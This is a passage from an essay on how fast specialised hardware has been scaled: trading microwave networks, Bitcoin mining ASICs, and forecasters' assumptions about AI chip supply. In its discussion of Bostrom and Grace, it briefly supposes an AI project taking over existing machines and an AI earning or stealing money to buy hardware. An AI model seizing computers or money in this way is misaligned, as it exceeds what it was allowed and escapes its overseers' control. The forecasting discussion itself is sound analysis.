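The time saved is less certain than most accounts suggest. Budish and his co-authors say Spread's cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Laughlin and colleagues put the fastest earlier connection at 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds one way, against 6.65 for Spread's, so by their figures the cable saved only 1.2 to 2.6 milliseconds per round trip. The 3-millisecond saving may come from comparing Spread's cable with ordinary ones instead of the fastest.

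Fibre could not get much faster. A Spread executive told WatersTechnology (*Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link*) that light would need about 12.5 milliseconds for the round trip even in a perfectly taut fibre. Microwaves travel through air roughly 1.5 times as fast as light travels through glass, so a chain of radio towers could beat any fibre cable.

AT&T had already opened a microwave route between New York and Chicago in 1949. A dish on one tower sends the signal to a dish on the next. The Earth's curvature blocks the signal after about 70 kilometres, so the route needs about 20 hops. Anyone who wants to run such links on the usual licensed frequencies must apply to the FCC, which publishes the applications. The companies often applied under names that hid the real user, but Laughlin and colleagues wrote software that pieced together 15 complete routes from the records.

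The earliest licence application dates from 22 September 2010, five weeks after Spread announced that its cable was in service. Two more networks first applied that December, eight in 2011 and four by the end of March 2012. Laughlin and his co-authors estimate, very approximately, that a builder in a hurry could finish a network within six to 12 months of starting the licensing process. On that assumption, one network may have been operating in early 2011, and up to six by summer 2012.

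| Connection from Chicago to New Jersey | One-way time (milliseconds) | Estimated cost to build |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest fibre in April 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 | – |
| Spread Networks, August 2010 | 6.65, later 6.55 | $300 million |
| Fifteen microwave networks with licences or applications by September 2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 | $4.5 million to $20 million each |
| Light in a straight line | 3.93 | – |

The endpoints differ slightly from row to row, so gaps of a tenth of a millisecond mean little.

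Because a licence does not prove that a network works, the researchers looked for the networks' effects in trading records from 558 days between April 2010 and August 2012. For every millisecond in which the futures price changed in Chicago, they added up the changes in SPY orders in New Jersey during each of the 30 milliseconds before and after. GPS clocks timed the events in both places, so the lag shows how long the price information took to arrive. The first reactions came after 7 to 8 milliseconds in the spring of 2010, and after 3 to 4 milliseconds in August 2012.

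The most recent figure is slightly below 3.93 milliseconds, the shortest time in which any signal can make the trip. Some programs may have predicted price changes in Chicago, or firms may have timed orders to reach both markets together. The steady fall over two years still fits the licence dates well. As times fell, a trader who wanted to capture 95 per cent of the gains needed the news sooner, within 8 milliseconds at the start of the period and within 5 at the end, when even the best fibre was no longer fast enough.

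The microwave networks were faster than the cable, and their cost advantage was even larger. At about $250,000 per hop, the 20-hop route of the licensee Jefferson Microwave would have cost about $5 million, a sixtieth as much as Spread's cable. It was also the fastest of the 15 by the researchers' estimate, since fewer radios and a straighter path reduce both cost and delay. Some competitors used about 80 hops and paid more for a slower connection, apparently because they planned their routes badly.

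Together the 15 networks could carry about 3.4 gigabits per second, less than a two-thousandth of what one pair of Spread's fibres could carry in 2012. Traders didn't mind the low capacity, because the price changes they were waiting for amounted to about one bit per second.

By September 2013 microwaves had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, and Budish and colleagues called Spread's three-year-old cable obsolete. In 2017 the fibre company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half the cable's reported cost.

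Later entrants had trouble finding room for their dishes. The London Review of Books' *Be grateful for drizzle* reports that, according to traders, all the space on the towers nearest the shortest line was taken. New dishes also needed the FCC's permission because they can interfere with one another. The shortage was confined to this narrow strip of land. The FCC's database contained about 190,000 towers nationwide, and the 15 networks used about 490 of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Firms race to transmit Wall Street data at nearly light speed* (2013) reported that some firms were trying lasers and high-altitude balloons.

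### Why the race continued

Budish and his co-authors tested whether the profits disappeared as more traders became fast, using exchange records from 2005 to 2011 that were accurate to the millisecond. The prices of the E-mini and SPY move almost identically over a minute or an hour, but the link between them nearly disappears at very short intervals. In 2011 the median correlation between their price changes was 0.09 over ten milliseconds and 0.007 over one.

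They then measured how long each profitable price gap lasted and what a trader could have earned from it. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. Opportunities were more frequent in some periods than in others, almost entirely because prices were more volatile then.

Better cables can explain only a small part of that fall. Even before Spread, the fastest fibre carried a signal in under 8 milliseconds, so most of the 90-millisecond reduction must have come from faster computers and programs, and perhaps from more firms watching. The data also end before most of the microwave networks could have been in operation.

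The profit per opportunity persisted because one firm is always first, however small its lead. In the economists' model, every firm must invest in speed or lose to those that do, although all of them would be better off if none did. Ordinary investors pay for this through a wider gap between buying and selling prices. The economists propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example once a second, which would make a one-millisecond lead worth only a thousandth as much.

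Their explanation also suggests that a surge in demand can last longer when buyers are racing each other. For most goods, extra supply reduces what buyers will pay for the next unit, but in a race for first place, a competitor's new equipment is a reason to buy more. High-frequency traders' revenues fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012, by one estimate that Laughlin and colleagues cite, yet firms kept applying for licences throughout. AI developers competing to have the best model may have a similar motive, and might keep buying compute at prices that the work done with it wouldn't justify.

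### FPGAs instead of custom chips

As the links got faster, delays inside the traders' own machines mattered more. On an ordinary server, a price message passes from the network card through the operating system to a program, which works through its instructions and sends an order back the same way. Trading firms moved the most urgent steps to FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA can start to process a message while its last bits are still arriving, and it doesn't share its circuits with other programs.

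An ASIC, a chip designed for a single task, could be faster still, because it doesn't need the extra switches that make an FPGA adjustable. But it has to go through design, tape-out and a fab, and nobody can rewire it afterwards. Traders change their strategies often, and exchanges revise the format of their data. A firm that uses FPGAs can buy ready-made standard chips and load a new configuration as soon as its engineers have written and tested it.

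Trading firms also need few chips. Suppose, hypothetically, that an ASIC costs $10 million to design and takes 18 months to arrive, and that the firm needs 50 of them. The design alone costs $200,000 per chip, and competitors with FPGAs may have improved their own circuits several times before the first ASIC is ready. Bitcoin miners had good reason to choose ASICs because they needed huge numbers of chips for one unchanging calculation.

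FPGAs would be a poor way to expand AI capacity quickly. Their adjustable circuits take up much more silicon than fixed ones for the same arithmetic, so they would use more wafers for each unit of computing. They save time when a buyer needs a new design, but a sudden rise in AI demand would mostly require more copies of existing designs.

### How far the comparison with AI hardware goes

The microwave builders were quick partly because they needed few resources. They rented space on existing towers and used a mature kind of radio, which at least 13 manufacturers adapted for low delay within two years. Laughlin and colleagues put the total cost of the faster connections, including Spread's cable and five years of operation, at just over $500 million. The research firm Tabb Group projected that companies would spend $2.2 billion in 2010 on all trading infrastructure, from servers to cables,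 according to Wired's *Raging Bulls* (2012). Spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 is running at more than $2.2 billion a day.

An order that small leaves most suppliers well short of their limits, whereas doubling the output of AI accelerators would strain nearly every supplier involved. The traders were also paying for speed on one route, and a single chain of 20 hops could deliver news two milliseconds earlier to every firm that subscribed. A developer who wants twice as much computing, however, needs roughly twice as many chips of the same kind. The six to 12 months it took to build a microwave network is therefore no guide to how quickly AI capacity could double.

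The crowded towers are a better guide to how quickly computing capacity can expand. The builders had plenty of money and radios, but they ran short of frequencies and tower space for their dishes even though the route had only about 15 networks. Data centres can face a similar local shortage when they need a grid connection.

The fibre boom is closer to AI in scale than high-frequency trading is. The cheapest way for carriers to add capacity was to put new lasers on old cables. The operator of a data centre can do something partly similar by replacing old accelerators with newer ones that do more arithmetic per watt, without waiting for a new building or power line. But accelerators are the expensive part of a data centre and often the scarce one, whereas lasers cost little compared with digging a trench. Software that gets more work out of the same chips is a closer match, because it doesn't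 require any new hardware to be manufactured.

AI has no equivalent of dark fibre. A carrier could bury spare strands for little extra money and leave them unused for a decade. Few buyers would store accelerators for that long, since newer ones would soon outperform them. A fab costs nearly as much to own when idle as when full. The rise in rental prices in early 2026 also suggests that owners had few idle machines.

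Carriers in the 1990s had one advantage over the makers of chip tools in that their investors paid for cables years before customers needed them. These investors were so sure of future demand that they didn't wait for firm orders. If the owners of chip and memory companies became equally confident about AI, construction of new plants could start earlier than in past chip booms. Those owners would also bear the losses if the forecasts proved as wrong as the 1990s forecasts of internet traffic.

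## Bitcoin mining chips and the speed of custom hardware, 2012 onwards

Trading firms mostly stayed with FPGAs, but Bitcoin miners moved on to ASICs made only for mining. Nobody was selling such a chip in June 2012. By the end of 2013, several small companies were selling them, the quickest after less than six months of work. By then, miners had about 450 times as much computing power as in January 2013.

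### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared list of payments, and miners add new payments to it in blocks. To add a block, a miner's machine attaches a number, called a nonce, to a summary of the block and runs the result twice through SHA-256, a formula whose output looks like a random number. If the output is below a target, the block is valid and the miner earns newly created bitcoins. Otherwise, the machine tries another nonce. Nobody knows a better method than guessing. The hash rate is the number of guesses that all miners together make per second.

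Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of the test so that miners keep finding a block about every ten minutes. Anyone can read the difficulty in the record of blocks. At a difficulty of 1, about one guess in 2^32 (4.3 billion) succeeds, so finding a block every 600 seconds takes about 7 million guesses a second. In general:

hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 ÷ 600

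Bitcoin mining has a public measure of installed capacity that doesn't depend on company accounts, although it counts only machines that are switched on. Miners state speeds in GH/s (billions of guesses per second) or TH/s (trillions of guesses per second).

In 2013 miners together earned 25 bitcoins per block, or about 3,600 a day, no matter how many machines were running. Any income from a new machine therefore reduced what the existing machines earned.

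### Why mining suited quick chip design

Each guess a mining chip makes needs a short input and two passes of simple additions and bit shuffles. No guess depends on the result of another, so engineers could design one small circuit for a single guess and copy it until the die was full. Butterfly Labs, an American company, put 16 copies on its first chip. Ravi Iyengar, head of the later entrant CoinTerra, told Cutress in *The Rush to Bitcoin ASICs* (2013) that control circuits took up less than 2 per cent of his company's die.

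Mining also tolerates errors. If a chip gets a guess wrong, the miner loses only that guess, and an ordinary processor can check any valid block the chip reports. *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies*, the textbook of Princeton University's Bitcoin course, gives the example of a graphics card that runs 50 per cent faster than it should and fails on 30 per cent of its guesses. It still finds 5 per cent more blocks than before, because 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. Mining companies could also accept scrapping many chips. Bitcoin Magazine's *Avalon Ships Bitcoin’s First Consumer ASICs* reported that up to 30 per cent of the first chips at one company, ASICMiner, had failed, compared with less than 5 per cent at a normal fab. A company with a 30 per cent failure rate has to make about 1.43 times as many chips as it would if none failed, but it doesn't need a new design.

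Miners had a strong reason to hurry, because a machine's income fell every week as competitors switched on theirs. For most of 2013 and 2014, the hash rate grew by about 25 per cent each fortnight, according to the Princeton textbook. If that growth is steady, a machine earns 20 per cent fewer bitcoins each fortnight than in the one before. Over its whole life it earns five times its first fortnight's income, almost half of it in the first six weeks. A machine loses 36 per cent of its lifetime income if it arrives four weeks late, and about 94 per cent if it arrives six months late.

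A chip that was 20 per cent slower than planned but on time was therefore worth more than a full-speed chip a month later. Taylor (2017) writes that the first ASIC makers focused on releasing a working design quickly, even if it wasn't the best possible.

### From ordinary processors to ASICs

When Bitcoin started in January 2009, miners used their computers' ordinary processors (CPUs). In the autumn of 2010, programmers released mining software for graphics cards (GPUs), which are good at doing many similar calculations at once. Miners could switch as soon as they downloaded the program and bought a card. By 2011, according to stories the Princeton textbook calls folklore, miners were buying so many cards that gamers had trouble finding some models in shops.

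FPGA designs followed in June 2011. They used much less electricity than graphics cards but cost at least as much for the same speed. A $450 graphics card cost about $670 per GH/s, and Butterfly Labs' $599 FPGA machine about $720. The first ASIC machine on sale, from a small Chinese group called Avalon, cost about $20 per GH/s.

| Hardware | Miners started using this type | Speed of one unit (GH/s) | Watts per GH/s |
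|---|---|---|---|
| Fast six-core CPU | 2009 | 0.03 | – |
| AMD 7970 graphics card | 2010 | 0.65 | 300 to 385 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 2011 | 0.86 | 45 to 70 |
| Avalon, 110 nm ASICs | January 2013 | 66 | 7 to 9 |
| KnCMiner Jupiter, 28 nm ASICs | October 2013 | 576 | 1 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9, 16 nm ASICs | in use by 2017 | 13,500 | 0.1 |

FPGAs were used for mining for only a year and a half before ASICs made them unprofitable. The design work was still useful, because the first ASICs were loosely based on FPGA circuits. Among the ASIC makers, Butterfly Labs had already sold FPGA machines, and a founder of Avalon had designed a popular FPGA board.

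### The race to ship

Butterfly Labs started the race to build custom mining chips in June 2012, when it announced a 65 nm chip and took orders worth $250,000 on the first day. Its plans worried other miners, because a company that owned all the fast chips could control the network. In early July three people in China founded ASICMiner, partly to prevent this. Yifu Guo, one of Avalon's founders, told Bitcoin Magazine that serious work on his chip began for the same reason.

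| Company and node | Start | Tape-out | Planned first shipment | First shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Labs, 65 nm | Announced June 2012 | – | October or November 2012 | April 2013 |
| ASICMiner, 130 nm | Founded July 2012 | About late September 2012 | October or November 2012 | Own machines running by 14 February 2013 |
| Avalon, 110 nm | Serious work from about June 2012 | Shortly after ASICMiner | Late February 2013 | 19 January 2013 |
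| Bitfury, 55 nm | – | – | – | Mid-2013; samples by June |
| KnCMiner, 28 nm | Founded May 2013 | – | End of September 2013 | October 2013 |
| CoinTerra, 28 nm | April 2013 | Announced 11 November 2013 | December 2013 | 31 January 2014 |

Avalon won, about seven months after it started serious work. Its first customer, the programmer Jeff Garzik, received a machine on 30 January 2013 and earned about 15 bitcoins on the first day. ASICMiner took about as long. It had raised around $160,000 by selling shares online and planned to run its machines itself, so it did not have to ship them.

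Butterfly Labs' first customers waited about five months longer than promised, and those at the back of the queue waited much longer. The mining blogger mrb, in *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, wrote that the company was due to ship in October 2012, but Taylor gives November. Cutress initially reported that it was almost a year behind on various models. The company replied that its first machines had been due in November and had started shipping in April, which it called a six-month delay, although those dates are five months apart. Both accounts can be right, because Taylor says Butterfly Labs took nearly a year to clear its backlog.

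Much of the delay came from the chip's power consumption, which was four to eight times higher than planned and forced engineers to redesign all the machines. The smallest model was supposed to hold one chip but shipped with two to reach the advertised speed. The company also changed the chip package late in development because of heat. Guo thought his competitors were late because they had no existing relationship with a chip manufacturer and relayed dates that other companies gave them.

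Other companies never delivered a chip. The bASIC project planned to ship a 90 nm chip in November 2012, but it closed and had to refund its customers. Taylor counted more than 37 ASIC projects by 2017, and the average project was surely slower than the successful ones in the table.

Bitfury saved time by taking a large risk. A chip company normally starts with a shared test run, in which several customers split the cost of one set of masks, the stencils for printing circuits on a wafer. It tests its samples and corrects mistakes before paying for its own masks. ZeptoBars' *Bitfury* (2013) reported that Bitfury skipped this step and immediately ordered a full set of masks. The chip worked the first time, although its designer had previously worked only with FPGAs.

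KnCMiner, a Swedish company, promised at the start of June 2013 to have a working machine by 30 September (KnCMiner, 2013). A courier delivered the chips about a day before the deadline, and the company filmed the finished machine 45 minutes before midnight. It claimed to have gone from checking the chip to volume production in 24 hours instead of the usual four to six months. That speed requires ordering production wafers before testing any chips, so a design mistake would have ruined the whole order.

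*Bitcoin ASIC in Chips-to-$ Race* (Merritt, 2014) reported that CoinTerra designed its chip and shipped a machine in eight months. But Iyengar told Cutress that the company started in April 2013, more than nine months before it announced its first delivery on 31 January 2014 (CoinTerra, 2014). The eight-month figure is right if counted from about June. CoinTerra had planned to tape out in October and ship in December, so it was at least a month late.

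When Cutress interviewed Iyengar in August 2013, the network's hash rate was 500 TH/s, so one of CoinTerra's 2 TH/s machines would have earned a 250th of all new bitcoins. By the end of December, it would have earned about a 5,000th. The machines also used nearly twice as much power as planned. Taylor writes that Bitfury's older 55 nm chips, which had a head start of several months, were more energy-efficient than the 28 nm chips of CoinTerra and its competitor HashFast. According to Taylor, this contributed to both companies going out of business. CoinTerra filed for bankruptcy in January 2015.

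### Was this the fastest turnaround in chip history?

The Princeton textbook cites unnamed analysts as saying that Bitcoin ASICs may have had the fastest turnaround in the history of integrated circuits, from specifying a problem to delivering a working chip to users. Bitcoin Wiki's *ASIC* quotes Joseph Bonneau, a Princeton researcher, making the same claim in the online course.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the problem had been public since Bitcoin started in 2009 and the first ASICs came four years later. It makes more sense to measure from when a company begins work. By that measure, KnCMiner is the strongest example, with about four months from promise to working machine. Its chip must have spent much of that time in the fab. CoinTerra's 28 nm chips took 49 days from tape-out to being packaged and tested, which its design partner called unprecedented. If KnCMiner's chip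 took as long, it taped out around 10 August, and the engineers had about ten weeks to design it.

KnCMiner itself claimed only, in a press release, that it had the fastest development of any 28 nm device. That seems plausible, but no independent source has confirmed it.

Bitcoin ASICs may hold the speed record for fully custom chips that a new company designed and sold in large numbers, but other kinds of chips have been produced faster. In the winter of 1979 to 1980, Lynn Conway's MPC79 project at the research centre Xerox PARC collected chip designs from students at a dozen universities and returned packaged chips about a month after the deadline. Many of the students had designed their chips within a single term. In the 1980s, manufacturers also sold gate arrays, chips that were complete except for the last layers of wiring, and could deliver a custom version within weeks. However, the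 student chips were small experiments, and gate arrays are only partly custom.

### How much of the growth in 2013 came from better chips

Avalon's first 300 machines had a combined speed of 18 TH/s, which Bitcoin Magazine put at about 80 per cent of the network at the time. The network's hash rate in January 2013 was therefore about 22 TH/s. At the end of December 2013 the difficulty was about 1.2 billion, and it rose to 1.4 billion at the next adjustment, which implies a hash rate of about 10,000 TH/s, roughly 450 times the rate a year earlier.

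Electricity use is a better measure than chip counts for dividing this growth between better chips and more chips, because some mining chips were a few millimetres wide and others were the size of a large processor. If the hash rate grows 450-fold and the average machine becomes 150 times as efficient, total power consumption triples. The efficiency gain represents better chips, and the rise in power represents more of them.

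In January most miners used graphics cards and some used FPGAs, so the average was roughly 250 watts per GH/s. In December the new 28 nm and 55 nm machines used about 1 watt per GH/s, but many older ASICs were still running, so the average may have been about 1.5. On these assumptions, better chips account for a factor of about 170 and more hardware for a factor of less than 3. The network's power use would have risen from about 6 to 15 megawatts. Even if the December average were 3 watts per GH/s, better chips would still account for a factor of more than 80.

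Most of this progress came from catching up with existing manufacturing technology. Within nine months, miners moved from 130 nm, a process chipmakers had introduced more than ten years earlier, to 28 nm. Buyers of AI accelerators can't repeat this, because those chips are already custom designs on advanced nodes.

The growth was also only partly a response to price. Butterfly Labs, ASICMiner and Avalon all started in 2012, when a bitcoin cost only a few dollars, and the price didn't peak until 2013, at $266 in April and $1,242 in November. KnCMiner and CoinTerra are better evidence of how quickly new companies can respond to high prices, because they started within weeks of the April peak. KnCMiner's machines reached customers about six months after that peak, and CoinTerra's about ten months after it.

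### Why small companies could do it so quickly

The first designs were cheap because they used old process nodes. The masks for Butterfly Labs' 65 nm chip cost about $500,000, according to Taylor. By mrb's account, a 110 nm design like Avalon's cost $200,000 to $300,000 in total. KnCMiner's 28 nm chip cost $4 million. Taylor, as quoted by Bitcoin Wiki, contrasts such budgets with those of other chip projects of the period, which reportedly cost $100 million or more.

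The teams were also tiny. ASICMiner had three founders, and mrb described Avalon as a project of two people. Avalon's team designed the circuits and had a specialised company do the final layout for TSMC's 110 nm process. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) emphasises that early users organised and paid for all this themselves, and that their machines were far better at mining than anything the large computer and chip companies offered.

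Customers paid in advance, which also removed the doubt that makes suppliers hesitate when orders surge. Avalon sold its first 300 machines for about $1,300 each before building them, and the $390,000 covered the design. KnCMiner raised its $4 million in three days. A data-centre company paid for Bitfury's design in return for the first 40,000 chips. Customers accepted these terms because a machine that arrived early could pay for itself in weeks, but they bore the losses when a company delivered late or failed.

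Spare capacity on old production lines probably helped, but miners needed so few wafers that their orders would hardly have strained a busy fab. Avalon's first batch of about 90,000 chips, each 16 square millimetres, would fit on about 20 modern 300-millimetre wafers. If every chip in the network at the end of 2013 had matched CoinTerra's, which delivered about 1.5 GH/s per square millimetre, the whole network would have fitted on about 100 wafers. The real number was several times higher because many chips were older, but a large fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month.

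Small orders can also move through a fab faster. A wafer spends much of its time waiting for the next machine, and for an extra fee a fab can move a few wafers to the front of every queue. It can't do this for all wafers, because moving one ahead makes the others wait longer. This may be how CoinTerra got finished chips 49 days after tape-out, while Epoch AI assumes roughly 16 weeks for AI accelerators.

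A company with a simple, unchanging calculation could probably still get a custom chip within a year today, if it used an old process node, needed only a few hundred wafers and could tolerate some faulty units. AI accelerators take longer to design and have to run models that change every few months. Of the conditions that helped Bitcoin mining chips arrive quickly, prepayment is the one AI developers can most easily copy.

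### When miners needed ordinary factory output

Bitcoin mining chips went from 130 nm to 16 nm in two and a half years, reaching what was then the most advanced node in mid-2015. Miners then had to wait for fabs to develop smaller nodes, so the first 7 nm mining machines did not appear until the second half of 2018. In 2020, CoinDesk expected that miners would soon stop competing mainly on hardware unless someone invented a radically new technology.

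| Date | Hash rate (TH/s) | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 22 | – |
| August 2013 | 500 | 22 |
| End of December 2013 | 10,000 | 20 |
| March 2015 | 350,000 | 35 |
| July 2017 | 6 million | 17 |
| October 2018 | 53 million | 9 |
| May 2021 | 180 million | 3.4 |

The figures for 2018 and 2021 follow from the difficulty, using the formula above.

From the end of 2013 to July 2017, Bitcoin's hash rate grew 600-fold. The best machines became about ten times as efficient in that time, so most of the growth, a factor of about 60, came from more hardware. The Antminer S9, made by the Chinese company Bitmain, contained 189 chips. Matching the network's hash rate in July 2017 would have taken nearly 450,000 S9s, with 84 million chips in total.

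Demand jumped in the second half of 2017, when Bitcoin's price rose from about $2,500 in July to almost $20,000 in December and miners wanted as many machines as they could get. Most machines still used 16 nm chips, so the 15 months from July 2017 are a rare test of how quickly manufacturers can produce more of an existing design on a fairly advanced node. The hash rate rose from 6 million TH/s in July to about 14 million at the end of December, roughly 1.5 million a month, and then by more than 4 million a month in the first nine months of 2018. Monthly deliveries had therefore roughly tripled, although a little of the faster growth came from some manufacturers' slightly better chips.

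Bitcoin's hash rate peaked about ten months after its price did. Between December 2017 and October 2018, the price fell by about two-thirds, but the hash rate nearly quadrupled as new machines kept arriving. Miners had ordered many of these machines during the boom, and once they owned them, running them was worthwhile as long as the income covered the electricity. When the price dropped again in November, owners switched off so many machines that the mining difficulty fell by almost a third before the end of the year.

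The manufacturers were cautious, as the makers of chip tools had been in earlier booms. In April 2018, TSMC, which made most of the chips, lowered its growth forecast for the year, partly because it was unsure how much miners would order. It could meet the surge in orders from existing lines because mining was a small part of its business, and it had no reason to build a fab for customers who might disappear within months.

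The 2018 surge in mining chips suggests that a foundry can triple its output of one simple chip within about a year by giving it more of the wafer capacity on existing lines. But mining chips needed neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so the shortages that limit AI accelerator production didn't affect them.

Electricity also became a larger concern. The Princeton textbook estimated the network's consumption in early 2015 at between 117 and 367 megawatts. *Pick a nonce and try a hash*, in the London Review of Books, cites a May 2018 paper that put it at 2.5 gigawatts or more. Miners looked for sites with cheap power, and the largest mine at the time, in Inner Mongolia, had more than 20,000 machines.

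The business also became harder to enter. By 2022 Bitmain and MicroBT dominated the market, and Fortune (2022) wrote that a new chip from Intel might be their first major challenger. Intel was proud to have brought the chip to market less than a year after finishing the design. CoinTerra had needed less than three months from announcing its tape-out to delivering a machine, but Intel had to meet a higher standard because its chip was competing with mature ASICs rather than graphics cards. Proto, a company that makes mining chips, writes that work on a chip now often starts years before it leaves the fab, and that one mistake at tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

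### China's ban in 2021

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and provinces closed their mines one after another over the following weeks. At the time, China had roughly half of the world's mining machines. Between May and July the mining difficulty fell from 25 trillion to 13.7 trillion, which means the hash rate dropped from about 180 to 98 million TH/s. The hash rate then nearly doubled in six months, and the difficulty passed its old peak in January 2022.

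This recovery is weak evidence of how quickly factories can produce hardware, because most of the missing machines still existed. Their owners had unplugged them and had to sell them or ship them abroad, mainly to North America and Central Asia, and find buildings with enough power. New machines from Bitmain and MicroBT arrived in the same months and sped up the recovery, but the hash rate doesn't show by how much because it combines old and new machines.

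The episode is better evidence about how long it takes to move computing hardware to another country. Mining machines are among the easiest computers to move. They are the size of a shoebox, most are fan-cooled, and they need only a power socket and a slow internet connection. Even so, the network took about half a year to recover. AI racks are far heavier, often need liquid cooling, and need fast connections to each other, so moving them would probably take longer.

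## What AI forecasters assumed about hardware supply, 2010 to 2023

To predict how suddenly AI would improve once it was about as capable as people, researchers had to make assumptions about hardware supply. Some thought developers could buy as much hardware as they needed, while others expected chip supply to hold AI back within a few years.

### Hardware that already exists

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) considers what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone wrote the software. Computing would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first developers to succeed could afford to run many copies at once. Suppose the hardware for one AI costs $1 million today and its price halves every two years. A billion dollars would buy enough hardware for 1,000 AIs if the software were finished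 now, and for 32,000 if it took another ten years. A late breakthrough could therefore have more sudden effects than an early one.

This situation is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts it with the case in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AIs would be costly and remain rare for a while.

Even with an overhang, a developer that already has a tenth of the world's AI chips can increase its computing power at most tenfold, and only if all the other owners rent it their machines.

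### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made claims about both existing hardware and new production in the fourth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion post from an online reading group that Katja Grace led that year, summarises the chapter. Bostrom's starting point is an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

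Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the speed unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles. This relationship is true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change as AI approaches human level.

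Bostrom thought that hardware could be easy to expand. A project could increase its computing power by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. In the longer run, he expected chips to keep improving, and he thought installed capacity might grow quickly if demand from AI drove up prices.

Taking over existing machines is much faster than making new chips, which takes months. Bostrom called a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate transition was likely. In a fast transition, a project could get more hardware only by taking over machines that already exist.

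Buying more hardware is also easy only for a small buyer. A company with a thousandth of the world's AI chips can roughly double its stock by doubling its budget, but a company with half of them would mostly push up the price until factories produced more. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably no longer small buyers, because together they were using as much as a fifth of the world's AI compute.

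### Would developers already have bought the hardware?

Grace doubted that developers would still have cheap, useful hardware left to buy when their AI reached human level. If more hardware could partly make up for worse software, they would probably have bought it earlier. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI could quickly learn from the whole internet, but Grace thought its developers would presumably have had it read most of the internet already. She also noted that the gains from buying extra hardware and from reading the internet could each happen only once. She thought it reasonable to expect continued rapid growth in hardware, but this would help any software project, not just AI.

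One reader replied that hardware might become useful all at once if AI below some threshold couldn't exploit it, but admitted that this didn't explain why such a threshold would exist. The reader also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware, but thought this would matter only for a tiny project, because a large government programme would already have enough money.

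The argument about earnings seems stronger. A company buys hardware until the next dollar spent on it no longer brings in a dollar. If a better model makes each hour of computing more valuable, even a rich company will want more hardware. Events have partly supported both Grace and the reader. AI developers bought enormous numbers of chips before there was undisputed human-level AI, and they wanted still more as their models improved.

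A better reply to Grace is that training an AI model now takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the machines used for training can run many copies once they are free. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) estimated that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 methods, and that running it would take 10^16 operations per second. If training lasts 10 million seconds, or about four months, the machines must perform 10^29 operations per second. That is enough to run 10 trillion copies, which is also Davidson's figure.

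The number is very uncertain, and part of that computing power would come from better algorithms rather than chips. But even if training took only 10^31 operations, the same calculation would give 100 million copies. Developers could therefore have an overhang even if they had bought every chip they could get. However, many copies of an AI are not equivalent to one much smarter AI, and the developers might prefer to use the machines to train its successor.

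Grace also looked for evidence that extra money speeds up technical progress. Government funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of progress she found hardly changed. She had not examined these measures closely, and they track how good a technology is, not how much of it factories make. Still, they fit the idea that a jump in demand increases chip production sooner than it improves the chips.

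### Few factories

The essayist Gwern emphasised how hard chips are to make, and argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could delay the digital emulation of human brains by regulating chip factories. Many of the essay's figures date from around 2012. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. Around 20 manufacturers could produce chips at 130 nm, an old process node, but only five could do so at 20 or 22 nm.

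Gwern attributed this concentration to the cost of a fab, which rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $9.3 billion or more for a TSMC fab in 2012. At that rate, the cost doubled about every five years, more slowly than the three or four years in the industry sayings he quotes. The increase still drove many companies out of the most advanced manufacturing. Production also gets cheaper and better as a chipmaker makes more chips, which gives the largest companies a further advantage.

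A concentrated industry is easy to disrupt, as Gwern argued, but it isn't necessarily slow to expand. A buyer would need to convince only a few companies, and they already know how to build the most advanced fabs. The stronger reason to expect slow growth is that each fab is a large bet on future demand. Intel stopped work on Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction on a project it had expected to cost more than $10 billion.

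### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

Researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used to train the largest AI models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked in *AI and Compute* (2022) how long this growth could last.

The forecasters first calculated how much training would cost at the rental prices of the time if computing use followed the trend. They assumed that developers could get as many chips as they were willing to pay for.

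| Date | Cost of the largest training run, if the trend continued |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | More than $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, a year of the Apollo programme at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | The whole GDP of the United States |

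Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later.

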